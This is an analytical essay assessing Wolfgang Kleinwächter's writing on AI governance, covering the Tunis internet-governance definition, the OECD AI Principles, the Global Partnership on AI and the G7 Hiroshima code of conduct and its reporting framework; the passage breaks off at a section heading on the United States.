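# Wolfgang Kleinwächter on the OECD AI Principles, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

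## Who Kleinwächter is and how he thinks about governing technology

Wolfgang Kleinwächter is professor emeritus of internet policy and regulation at Aarhus University in Denmark. Since the early 1990s he has worked on internet governance, the making of rules for a network that no single state or company runs. In recent years he has also written regularly about governing artificial intelligence, including the efforts of mostly Western groups of states: the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019; the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which is now part of the OECD; and the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 group of industrial democracies began in 2023. He approaches these efforts with ideas from the long negotiations over the internet, in which he took part.

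Kleinwächter taught a master's course on internet policy at Aarhus from 1997 to 2015, according to the profile *Wolfgang Kleinwächter* of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international expert group on which he also sat. From 2013 to 2015 he was on the Board of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. From 2014 to 2016 he was special ambassador of the NETmundial Initiative, which grew out of a São Paulo conference on principles for running the internet. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had earlier appointed him to the Working Group on Internet Governance, as the Internet Governance Forum notes in *Kleinwaechter, Wolfgang*, and that appointment did more to shape his thinking.

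That group had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005. One of their tasks was to define "internet governance". Kleinwächter now recommends their definition as a starting point for AI. He knows its history first-hand and has an interest in its success.

### The Tunis definition

The United Nations held its World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. In Geneva, governments could not agree on whether the existing institutions were fit to manage the internet, so they asked for a working group to prepare for the second meeting. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) defined internet governance as governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying "shared principles, norms, rules,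 decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The governments in Tunis adopted this definition almost word for word as paragraph 34 of their closing document, the Tunis Agenda.

In *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, a 2026 CircleID essay that includes his written statement of 23 April to a UN consultation, Kleinwächter draws three elements from the working group's definition. The first is that all stakeholders take part, meaning every group that helps to run the network or is affected by the results. The second is that they share principles and decisions. The third is that they treat technical and political questions together, which he calls a "holistic approach". This third element rests on the words "evolution" and "use". Engineers do much of the work on how the internet evolves, while its use raises questions of security,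 trade and human rights. Some members of the working group had wanted a narrower definition, limited to names, addresses and protocols.

The Tunis Agenda also contains passages that favour state authority. In paragraph 35 the same governments recognised that policy authority over public policy questions on the internet "is the sovereign right of States". They described civil society's role as important "especially at community level". By Kleinwächter's account, some government members of the working group had insisted on the phrase "in their respective roles" to protect their special status, and had blocked wording under which all groups would work on an equal footing. He quotes the sovereignty clause in his 2024 GISWatch essay *The role of governments in policy and regulation in the digital sphere* and grants that the phrase about roles has a "diplomatic ambiguity".

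Kleinwächter overstates the Tunis Agenda's provision for shared decision-making. In the GISWatch essay he writes that it refers to "sharing of decision making", but paragraph 34 includes only shared decision-making *procedures*, and a procedure that everyone accepts can still end with a vote among states. The definition gives all groups a place in the process without specifying who decides.

Kleinwächter sees no single multistakeholder model, and thinks the roles of governments and others should vary with the subject. He writes for GISWatch that law-making is primarily a responsibility of governments, but that laws for a networked world will not last unless business, civil society, academia and engineers help to build them. Engineers lead on technical standards, governments naturally play a strong part in international cybersecurity, and each side should listen to the other. He separates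 governance *of* the internet, which covers the protocols and addresses that have to be the same everywhere, from governance *on* the internet, which covers how people use them and can differ between countries. AI falls into the second category. He does not accept consultation as a substitute for a share in the decision. He observes that more and more governments consult companies and civil society before they act, but that it remains unclear how such "input" becomes "impact".

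### His two models

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, manages the domain name system, which makes a web address lead to the same place from anywhere in the world. Until the end of September 2016, it did part of this work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Managing IP reported in *Domain name system transitions to private sector* that when the contract ended, ICANN became a non-profit organisation overseen by internet users, businesses, registries and governments, which have an advisory committee there. Kleinwächter sees the years since the contract ended as proof that the technical community can run such a system day to day without high risks.

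The governments in Tunis asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) as a place where all stakeholders could discuss internet policy. They gave it no oversight function and made it non-binding, although it may offer recommendations on emerging issues. Kleinwächter defends this restriction. He recalls that people in Tunis feared the forum would become a battlefield between governments if it had the power to make decisions, and thought people might speak freely if it didn't. He also sees a drawback, a "missing link" between IGF discussions and the intergovernmental organisations where states make decisions.

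The two institutions support his case unevenly. ICANN makes decisions with many groups involved, but only in a narrow technical field. The IGF can discuss almost any question of internet policy but makes no decisions. Neither is an example of governments, companies and citizens jointly making binding rules on a politically contested matter, which governing AI would require if "sharing" is to mean what Kleinwächter wants it to mean.

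### Clubs, the UN and all stakeholders

International rules for a technology can come from a club of some states, from all states together, or from a process in which states are one group among several. The OECD and the G7 are plurilateral clubs. Their members have broadly similar political systems, which makes agreement easier, and they do not wait for other states to agree. States outside the club have no vote on the result, even where it affects them.

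Most UN bodies are intergovernmental, so only states decide. Every member state has a seat in the General Assembly, so a text adopted there can claim a backing that no smaller group of states can give. The language is often vague, because governments that censor the internet and governments that oppose censorship have to accept the same words. In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society and technical experts join governments as participants in their own right. That brings in the people who build and run the systems, but it also raises the questions of whom a company or a campaign group represents and how the outcome becomes law anywhere.

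Which states belong to a body is a separate question from whether anyone besides states has a say in its decisions. A club of states can invite companies to help draft a code and remain an exclusive club, and it can admit dozens of new member states and still exclude civil society. The complaint that a body is too Western therefore needs a different remedy from the complaint that its governments keep the decisions to themselves.

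Both complaints are older than the AI debate. In 2005 the Working Group on Internet Governance, of which Kleinwächter was a member, noted that the OECD and similar institutions were "not generally global in their membership", which left developing countries without a forum for internet policy. The group recommended a new space for dialogue, open to all stakeholders and preferably linked to the UN. It could not agree on how the internet should be overseen, so it put forward four proposals and left the choice to the summit. Under one of them, governments would lead a Global Internet Council anchored in the UN, with companies and civil society as advisers. Another proposed no new oversight body.

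Kleinwächter seems to prefer governance by multistakeholder networks to governance by states. At the end of *Internet Governance Outlook 2024*, on CircleID, he recalls that the sociologist Manuel Castells expected policy-making to move from state hierarchies to borderless networks. Kleinwächter thinks it is instead moving from multistakeholder networks to intergovernmental hierarchies, and that this has brought "more polarization than collaboration".

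### What carries over from the internet to AI

Kleinwächter told the UN in April 2026 that the debate on AI governance "doesn't start from scratch". He points out that AI depends on the internet, that the IGF has had AI on its agenda since the mid-2010s, and that the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe had all adopted texts on it before the UN set up its own scientific panel and Global Dialogue. His larger claim is that all three elements of the Tunis definition apply to AI. He argues that no group can manage AI alone, and he fears "subordination, exploitation and political tyranny" if one group dictates the terms. Sharing now includes open source software and open data as well as transparency and accountability, and the holistic approach covers law, economics, culture and ethics alongside the technology.

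Kleinwächter added the demand for open source himself; paragraph 34 does not contain it. Someone could accept that companies and civil society should take part in governance and still doubt that developers should publish their most capable models, which others could misuse. Kleinwächter does not separate the two positions in his statement.

His position has also changed. In the 2024 Outlook he argued that the Tunis definition already covered AI, and that new labels such as "AI governance" had produced "more confusion than clarity". He wondered whether a body like ICANN might suit AI. Two years later he asked the UN to work towards a separate definition of AI governance and acknowledged two differences between AI and the internet.

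One difference is the level of risk. Twenty-five years ago, he writes, people saw the internet mainly as a source of opportunities, and its dangers concerned the technical security of networks. AI offers more opportunities and higher risks, and the risks are now political. He cites the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who likened unregulated AI to a car without brakes or a steering wheel. Regulators set rules for brakes and steering wheels in the car industry, and Kleinwächter concludes that AI needs rules "much more than Internet Governance" did.

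The other difference is autonomy. Some procedures on the internet ran automatically, but an institution was always responsible for the servers and registries. AI systems can act with far less human involvement. Kleinwächter's example is a weapon that identifies a person by facial recognition and decides to kill. He wants a human in the loop for every such decision, on grounds of human rights and international law.

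These concessions affect his argument more than he admits. If AI needs regulation in a way the internet did not, much depends on who can make regulation binding, and he says that is primarily governments. Companies and engineers could run the domain name system by rough agreement because mistakes there seldom endangered lives. The same arrangement looks weaker for autonomous weapons. Kleinwächter can reply, with good reason, that governments will write bad rules unless they involve the people who understand the systems. But this is an argument for broad participation, which is less than the shared decision-making he asks for elsewhere.

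Other critics reject the comparison itself. Kleinwächter describes two camps in *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a report he wrote for DENIC, the registry of German domain names. People with roots in the internet community want to build on the existing principles, while people from business, the technology companies, computer science and mathematics tend to see AI as something new that needs its own principles. The second camp points out that the internet's critical resources are names and addresses, which someone must coordinate, whereas AI's are data and algorithms, which by their nature cannot be coordinated globally.

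That is a serious objection to an ICANN for AI. Network operators have a practical reason to respect the common system of names, because a network that leaves it loses its connection to the rest, whereas an AI developer can ignore a common code of conduct and its model will work as well as before. The objection is weaker against the principles of openness and broad participation, which never depended on a scarce resource. Kleinwächter describes both camps neutrally in the DENIC text, but on CircleID he gives the first camp's advice not to "reinvent the wheel" as his own.

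### His essays and reports

Kleinwächter publishes on AI mainly in two places. One is CircleID, a website for commentary on internet infrastructure and policy. His author page, *Wolfgang Kleinwächter*, lists essays on UN negotiations, summits and security conferences. The best known series is the annual Internet Governance Outlook, which he began on 3 January 2013. He often gives his opinion in a sentence or two after a long stretch of reporting. In the 2024 Outlook, for example, he wrote "This sounds fine but says nothing" about a passage in the declaration from the first AI summit, held at Bletchley in Britain.

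The DENIC reports are drier. The series goes back at least to *Developments in the Internet Governance Environment from October to December 2023*, and the registry's blog page *Internet Governance* includes a report on October 2026, published on 17 November. The monthly reports are short, while the quarterly ones survey the whole field, from domain names to autonomous weapons, with a growing part devoted to AI. In the report for April to June 2026, he lists seven platforms for discussing AI, among them GPAI, HAIP, the UN and a papal encyclical, and finds few connections between them. He often attributes the criticism in these reports to unnamed "critics" or to developing countries with reservations, so it is not always his own verdict.

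Kleinwächter gets some dates and details wrong in both places. The 2024 Outlook dates the G20's AI principles to 2021, but the G20 endorsed them in 2019. The DENIC report for April to June 2026 gives the start of HAIP as 2024 in one passage and, correctly, as 2023 in another. The 2026 CircleID essay puts the Bletchley summit in February 2023 instead of November. The DENIC report also calls Anthropic's AI model Mythos "the Anthropic Myth", perhaps because of translation, since a few German words remain in the English text. These errors don't weaken his arguments about how to make rules, but facts about events, members and the wording of agreements have to come from the primary documents.

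## The OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

Kleinwächter describes the OECD as the first intergovernmental organisation to address AI. It held a forum on AI in 2016, and its ministers adopted the OECD AI Principles on 22 May 2019. The formal text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out. It contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI and five recommendations on government policy.

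| | Heading in 2019 | Heading since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | unchanged |
| | Human-centred values and fairness | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy |
| | Transparency and explainability | unchanged |
| | Robustness, security and safety | unchanged |
| | Accountability | unchanged |
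| Recommendations | Investing in AI research and development | unchanged |
| | Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem |
| | Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | the same, with "interoperable governance" added |
| | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | unchanged |
| | International co-operation for trustworthy AI | unchanged |

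The text under these headings is only a little more specific. Under the transparency principle, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should get enough information to challenge the result.

The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, which is now a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The word "content" extends the definition to generative AI. In May 2024 ministers added passages on disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability. They also wanted people to be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm. Kleinwächter's DENIC report for April to June 2026 presents the 2024 headings as those of 2019, but his *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* (CircleID, 2026) gives the original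 principles correctly.

In June 2019, a month after the OECD's decision, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. Kleinwächter writes in the Outlook that the G20 "did pioneer global AI policy" with this step. The OECD had done the drafting, but the G20 added the backing of large states outside the OECD, including China, India and Russia. G20 leaders reaffirmed the principles in Johannesburg in November 2025, at a summit that Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin did not attend.

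### The case for letting a club go first

Several OECD documents together support the case for starting with a limited group of states, partly because it is faster. The OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the result in May 2019. The Council of Europe also began work on AI in 2019 but did not produce a convention until 2024, although a binding treaty takes longer than a list of principles.

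The OECD could also draw on expertise from outside government. Its expert group had more than 50 members from ministries, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community. Government delegates then turned the group's preparatory work into a draft for ministers to adopt. In Kleinwächter's terms, the stakeholders outside government had input but did not share in the decision.

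Shared values and a non-binding text make agreement easier. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024), a blog post on the revision, argues that governments with different cultures and economies can adapt non-binding principles at a pace they can manage. States outside the OECD may also adhere, and by December 2023 eight had done so: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Including the EU, the number of adherents reached 47 in 2024.

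This is a good argument for having the OECD write the first draft, but a less convincing one for leaving later revisions to its members. The OECD Council adopted both revisions, so Egypt can adhere to the principles but has no vote in the body that changes them. A government can also sign without changing any law, which limits what the number of adherents proves.

### Did the principles set the standard?

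Kleinwächter writes in the Outlook that the five principles "did set the standard for subsequent discussions on AI regulation", including the EU's AI Act. He goes further in the DENIC report, saying they played a key role in the drafting of the AI Act, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention.

The best evidence for Kleinwächter's view is the definition of an AI system. The OECD (2024) reviewed its principles after five years and reported that both the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention had adopted its updated definition. That is a considerable success, because the definition determines which products and uses a law covers. But the wording dates from November 2023 and is separate from the five principles he credits. Other international texts also influenced the OECD, which replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones partly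 to align its definition with theirs.

The AI Act differs from the OECD Principles in what it requires of companies. Kleinwächter summarised the Act in DENIC's *Q4/2023*, his report on the last quarter of 2023. It sorts AI applications into four risk groups, requires tests and monitoring for models that pose systemic risks, and allows fines of up to 35 million euros. The OECD text has no risk groups or penalties. Unlike the OECD text, the Council of Europe convention binds the states that ratify it.

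UNESCO's Recommendation is voluntary, like the OECD's, but it deliberately avoids a single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology. It also states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, whereas the OECD principles list no unacceptable uses. All these texts value transparency, fairness and accountability. Many codes of ethics that companies and universities published in the same years did too, so shared themes are weaker evidence of influence than a shared definition would be.

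National policy offers some further support. According to the OECD's review, Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles for their AI strategies, and the British and Israeli principles for AI reflect them. The OECD also counted 1,020 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions and found much in common between national strategies and its own text. This broader finding is weaker evidence, because the OECD was assessing its own standard with information that governments had supplied, and almost any national AI strategy will include research funding and training. Kleinwächter's verdict holds for the vocabulary and general aims of regulation, but legislators in Brussels and treaty negotiators in Strasbourg worked out the obligations themselves.

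### How GPAI came about and who decides in it

Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI around the G7 summit of 2018, according to StudyIQ's *New Delhi Declaration*, a briefing for candidates in Indian civil service exams. The OECD's 2019 Recommendation already took account of their plan, then called an International Panel on AI. The OECD (2026) dates the partnership's founding to 15 June 2020, with the EU and fourteen countries, including India, Mexico and Singapore, as members.

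GPAI's purpose was to connect research with policy. Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD hosted the secretariat in Paris, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts.

In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, GPAI and the OECD merged their work on AI under the GPAI name. The merged body had 44 member countries, made up of all OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026.

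Kleinwächter's figure of 47 members in 2026 is correct if it includes the EU. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 countries and the EU. He is wrong about the "three offices in Montreal, Paris and Seoul", because the third is in Tokyo, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), as NICT's *What is GPAI?* confirms. National research institutions host these centres for GPAI's expert community, and the secretariat remains at the OECD.

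Governments make GPAI's decisions. Ministers give general direction in the Council, and officials meet twice a year in a Plenary that approves the work programme and decides on new members. Companies, trade unions, civil society and the technical community have representatives in the Council, but in the Plenary they are observers who can speak but not take part in decisions. More than 500 experts do technical work and give advice. Kleinwächter does not compare these arrangements with the Tunis definition. They would meet its requirement of broad participation, but fall short of the shared decision-making that he reads into it.

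### Useful tools and the charge of neo-colonialism

Kleinwächter noted complaints from the global South in late 2023 that AI had so far done little to overcome the digital divide. He reported that India, which had just taken the chair of GPAI, wanted to ease fears of an "AI North-South Divide". The merger during India's chairmanship combined the existing GPAI countries with the OECD's membership. It did little for the balance of members, because all the countries it added were OECD members. IEU Monitoring (2024), which carried the merger announcement, also reported an aim of attracting developing and emerging economies.

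By 2026 Kleinwächter had both praise and reservations. In the Outlook he wrote that the United States now takes part in GPAI and similar projects only as far as this serves its interests. In the DENIC report a few months later he counted three tools among GPAI's notable achievements:

- The AI Policy Navigator is a database in which users can look up and compare national AI policies.
- The Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI collects methods for problems such as bias and poor explainability, with reports from people who have used them.
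- The AI Policy Toolkit helps governments to identify priorities and find examples from other countries.

He gives no figures on who uses them. The policy database and the catalogue also grew out of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which opened in February 2020, four months before GPAI's launch. They count as GPAI achievements mainly because the two organisations have since merged.

In the same report, he writes that many developing countries, particularly in Africa, see GPAI mainly as a tool of Western states and think it pays too little attention to their interests. They fear "digital neo-colonialism". He says the OECD rejects this criticism and points to the openness of its instruments. Kleinwächter names no government that has made the criticism, cites no document for the OECD's response, and does not say which side he finds more convincing.

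The membership list supports the complaint about Western dominance, at least if "Western" includes OECD members such as Japan and Korea. Of the 46 countries, 38 belong to the OECD, and Senegal is the only African member. A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD principles, show an active commitment to responsible AI grounded in human rights, pay 20,000 euros a year and have suitable experts to nominate. A poor country may find the experts harder to provide than the money. The existing members decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep an applicant out.

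The OECD has a reasonable answer. In the OECD paper *Steering AI's Future*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) point out that the observatory's tools and data are free for users in developed and developing countries alike. Egypt adhered to the principles without joining the OECD. India, which has never belonged to the OECD, is a founding member of GPAI and has chaired it. No state has to follow the principles, so "colonialism" is a strong word for them.

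But letting other countries join does not resolve a complaint about who writes the rules. Kleinwächter describes a similar dispute in the Outlook, though he does not compare the two. Western states invited other countries to join the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, and most countries of the global South declined because they had played no part in drafting it. They could decline the OECD's invitation for the same reason. Voluntary texts can also have binding effects. An African company that sells an AI system in the EU has to comply with a law that uses the OECD's definition, although its government may have had no say in the wording.

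Wider membership would help with this problem, but it weakens another part of the OECD's case. Kleinwächter lists Saudi Arabia with India and Brazil as important members from the global South. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, but GPAI's founders committed the partnership to democratic values. If it admits more such governments, it will be harder to justify working in a smaller group on the basis of shared values.

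### The New Delhi meeting and the UN

GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit. Kleinwächter reports that they praised GPAI as a bridge between research and policy and referred to the Hiroshima process and the summit, but did not mention the UN's activities or the African and Chinese proposals. The co-chairs, from Singapore and Korea, published a summary (GPAI 2026) that confirms these omissions. Kleinwächter is less exact about what the summary contains, writing that the ministers acknowledged the summit's outcomes as a continuation of the Bletchley process, although the summary never mentions that process.

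It is hard to infer much about GPAI's attitude to the UN from this omission. The document is a short summary by two chairs, whereas the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* shows that the Council adopted full declarations at meetings from 2022 to 2024. Most of the summary concerns GPAI's own projects, such as tracking investment in AI and studying AI's effects on agriculture. Another is the policy toolkit, which GPAI wants to develop with countries and regions outside its membership.

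American opposition may have played a part, since the United States is a member of GPAI and had voted eight days earlier against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI. But the declaration of the AI Impact Summit also left out the UN's work on AI, as Kleinwächter observed in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in February 2026* (2026). China signed that declaration although, by his account, it is one of the UN process's main supporters, so signing a text that omits the UN's work doesn't necessarily mean opposing that work.

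Kleinwächter gives a more general judgment in his 2026 CircleID essay on AI and the UN, where he calls the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO "very supportive" of the UN process and places the OECD, with GPAI, "more in a 'wait and see' position". The OECD had been somewhat more active than this suggests. Perset and colleagues note that in 2024 it announced a partnership with the UN to work on regular scientific assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. The New Delhi summary does not mention that partnership either.

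## The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and its code of conduct

While the OECD principles cover all AI, the G7 started work in 2023 on guidance for the most advanced systems, as generative AI spread rapidly. The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. Its digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023. In DENIC's *Monthly Report 04/2023* (2023), Kleinwächter reported that the ministers discussed how to make their AI rules compatible and committed to the multistakeholder model of internet governance.

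Three weeks later, G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit there. Kleinwächter did not mention the new process in DENIC's *Monthly Report 05/2023* (2023). He wrote that the G7 had identified a "governance gap" because internet governance mechanisms were not keeping pace with technology. The communiqué passage he quotes is more cautious, as the leaders wanted to identify "potential gaps and fragmentation". He also reported that they supported the multistakeholder principle. On AI, the leaders promised to follow it in developing standards and looked forward to a dialogue with all stakeholders, but they did not offer stakeholders a share in the G7's own decisions.

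On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the leaders welcomed guiding principles and the Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7 (2023) called on developers of advanced AI to commit to the code and told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year. On 1 December, ministers endorsed that framework, which combines the code with principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI. In his DENIC report for April to June 2026, Kleinwächter writes that the ministers agreed on the framework immediately after the Hiroshima summit, but they took more than six months. The code was ready in five months, which supports the argument that a small group of states can act quickly.

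### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary and builds on the OECD principles. It calls on developers to:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, partly through independent external testing;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
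4. share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
6. protect their systems against hackers and disloyal insiders, including the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training);
7. help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
8. give priority to research on reducing risks;
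9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate;
11. manage the quality of their data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code is more specific about dangers than the OECD principles. Under the first action, developers should consider whether a system could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could interfere with critical infrastructure or copy itself. They should test it at several points, particularly before release. The G7 also declares some conduct unacceptable, such as deploying advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values or facilitate terrorism. But the code sets no thresholds, so each developer has to decide which test result should stop a release.

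The G7 wanted organisations to follow these actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so it is unfair to judge the code as a substitute for law, although it becomes one wherever governments never legislate.

### From the code to a published answer

The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply it. At Trento in March 2024, ministers planned monitoring tools, with support from the OECD, for organisations that voluntarily commit to the code. The plan appears in an annex to their declaration, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), 20 organisations from ten countries took part in a pilot that summer. The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7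 February 2025, and the first 17 reports appeared on 22 April.

The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. In the first section, which corresponds to the first action of the code, organisations explain how they identify and assess risks, for example through testing and incident reports. The OECD launched a revised version, HAIP 2.0, in late May 2026. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick-box answers with free text so that readers can count the organisations that report a practice and see how they carry it out. Between June and September, 31 organisations submitted reports.

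The revised questionnaire also covers AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human involvement. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* quotes an answer from a very small, unnamed firm, which examines what other software and data each of its AI tools can access and how far the tool could act without human involvement. That is a sensible way to apply the first action. A customer can learn from the quoted answer what the firm looks for, but not what it has found or whether it has ever rejected a tool.

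The new format allows some comparison. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of these report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight assess the tools, data and connected systems along with the model. All these figures are based on the organisations' own descriptions.

### Who reported and how well the answers compare

Kleinwächter cites an analysis from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in his criticism of the reports. For that analysis, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society representatives and people from AI companies. They found survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the responses can't represent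 the AI industry as a whole. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, are donors to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared.

In an annex, Bogen and colleagues list the organisations that reported:

| Country | Reports | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank |
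| United States | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, West Lake Research & Education Service |
| Canada | 2 | TELUS, TELUS Digital |
| Germany | 2 | Data Privacy and AI, KYP.ai |
| Denmark | 1 | Milestone |
| Israel | 1 | AI21 |
| Romania | 1 | MGOIT |
| South Korea | 1 | Fayston Preparatory School |

Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral have not reported. Nor has any organisation from Britain, France or Italy, although all three countries are G7 members. Kleinwächter says this is because the system is voluntary and not every developer feels obliged to report. That is consistent with the absence of Meta and xAI, but it doesn't explain the absence of Chinese developers. Only organisations based in an OECD or GPAI member country, or in another state that adheres to the OECD principles, may report. China is in none of these groups, so DeepSeek and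 Alibaba could not take part.

Kleinwächter leaves out a more serious criticism in the study. Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare because the OECD had let organisations choose what to report on. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information on particular models, and one concentrated on its models. The reports ran from nine to 60 pages. Anthropic's was ten pages long, four fewer than the South Korean school's, but length is a poor guide to how much an organisation disclosed, because a third of them relied heavily on links to other documents. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

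Most answers were general and difficult to verify. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly distinguish current practices from plans. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies under intense public scrutiny may disclose less detail than they could and refer readers to documents written for other purposes. If so, readers would still struggle to tell whose precautions work even if every company, including Meta and xAI, submitted a report. The study recommends that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did it and what they found.

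Bogen and colleagues also think that filling in the questionnaire can help an organisation clarify responsibilities and find gaps in its own policies, and that business customers can use the reports when choosing a supplier. This supports the favourable half of Kleinwächter's verdict, that the reports "have proved useful".

### The Friends Group

Japan launched the HAIP Friends Group in May 2024 as a voluntary group of countries that support the process, many of them outside the G7. By CAIDP's count, the group had 66 countries and regions in March 2026, when it held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo and announced an action plan. A separate Partners' Community had 38 members, among them AI companies, UN bodies and a few civil society organisations, including CAIDP.

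A government can join the Friends Group even if its companies cannot report. Bogen and colleagues name 13 countries where this is the case, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, although the position of the three EU members on their list is unclear. They recommend opening the framework to organisations from all Friends countries. That would widen participation, but the G7 would still write the code.

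Kleinwächter writes that the Friends Group has the task of developing a reporting system that distinguishes between large and small companies. He does not mention that the OECD had already launched HAIP 2.0, with a simpler questionnaire meant to attract smaller firms. He sees no links between HAIP and Indian, African or Chinese initiatives. This is too sweeping for India, at least, because the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* lists a February 2026 session on the framework in New Delhi, which the OECD and Japan hosted with Microsoft and the Indian company Infosys.

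### The case for a common reference

Defenders of HAIP value it as a text that governments with different laws can all use. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the policy framework as the first such package agreed by the G7's democratic leaders and a promising sign of international alignment. They add that the code closely follows existing policies in the G7 countries. The G7 lets each jurisdiction apply the code in its own way, so the EU can regulate by statute and another member can rely on guidance while both use the same list of actions. A company can then describe its tests and security measures in terms that officials and customers across the G7 recognise.

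Salesforce, which has submitted a report, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the framework reduces fragmentation in AI governance. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents HAIP 2.0 as a complement to the EU's rules. But a company that completes the HAIP questionnaire still has to comply with EU law. The questionnaire saves work only if regulators accept the same evidence, and the code doesn't oblige them to.

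In June 2025, CAIDP called HAIP "critical progress" but told the G7 that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It asked governments to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. This request is compatible with the defenders' case, because a common reference could also serve as a first draft for legislation.

### Did Kleinwächter change his mind?

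Kleinwächter's comments on HAIP seem to change direction twice. In January 2024, on CircleID, he mentioned it in one sentence, in a list of AI initiatives that illustrated a risk of "growing confusion". He did not assess the code, which was then about two months old. In January 2026, again on CircleID, he wrote that HAIP had become "a blueprint for policy frameworks for AI". By the middle of that year, in the DENIC report, he considered the companies' reports useful but "of only limited relevance".

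His three judgments can all be true, because he was probably judging different things. In 2024 he complained about the number of competing initiatives. The "blueprint" remark concerns the influence of the G7's text on governments, and the mid-2026 criticism concerns the reports that companies publish.

Kleinwächter's "blueprint" remark has the least support, because he names no law or national policy that follows the Hiroshima code. If the code closely matches policies that G7 members already had, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa observe, it looks more like a summary of those policies than a model for new ones. Countries outside the G7 may have borrowed from it since, but he would need to give an example to support the remark.

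He also treats the code and the reporting framework as one thing. In the DENIC report he describes the heart of HAIP as "the reporting system, i.e. the Voluntary Code of Conduct", and he says the Brookings analysis found weaknesses in the code, but that analysis, by Bogen and colleagues, examined the reporting framework. The code lists what developers should do, while the framework lets them publish their own accounts of what they do. A company can test its models carefully without filing a report, and a polished report doesn't prove that the testing was good. The gaps in participation therefore justify his verdict on the reports, but they don't show that the absent companies ignore the code.

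### How the United States treats its partners

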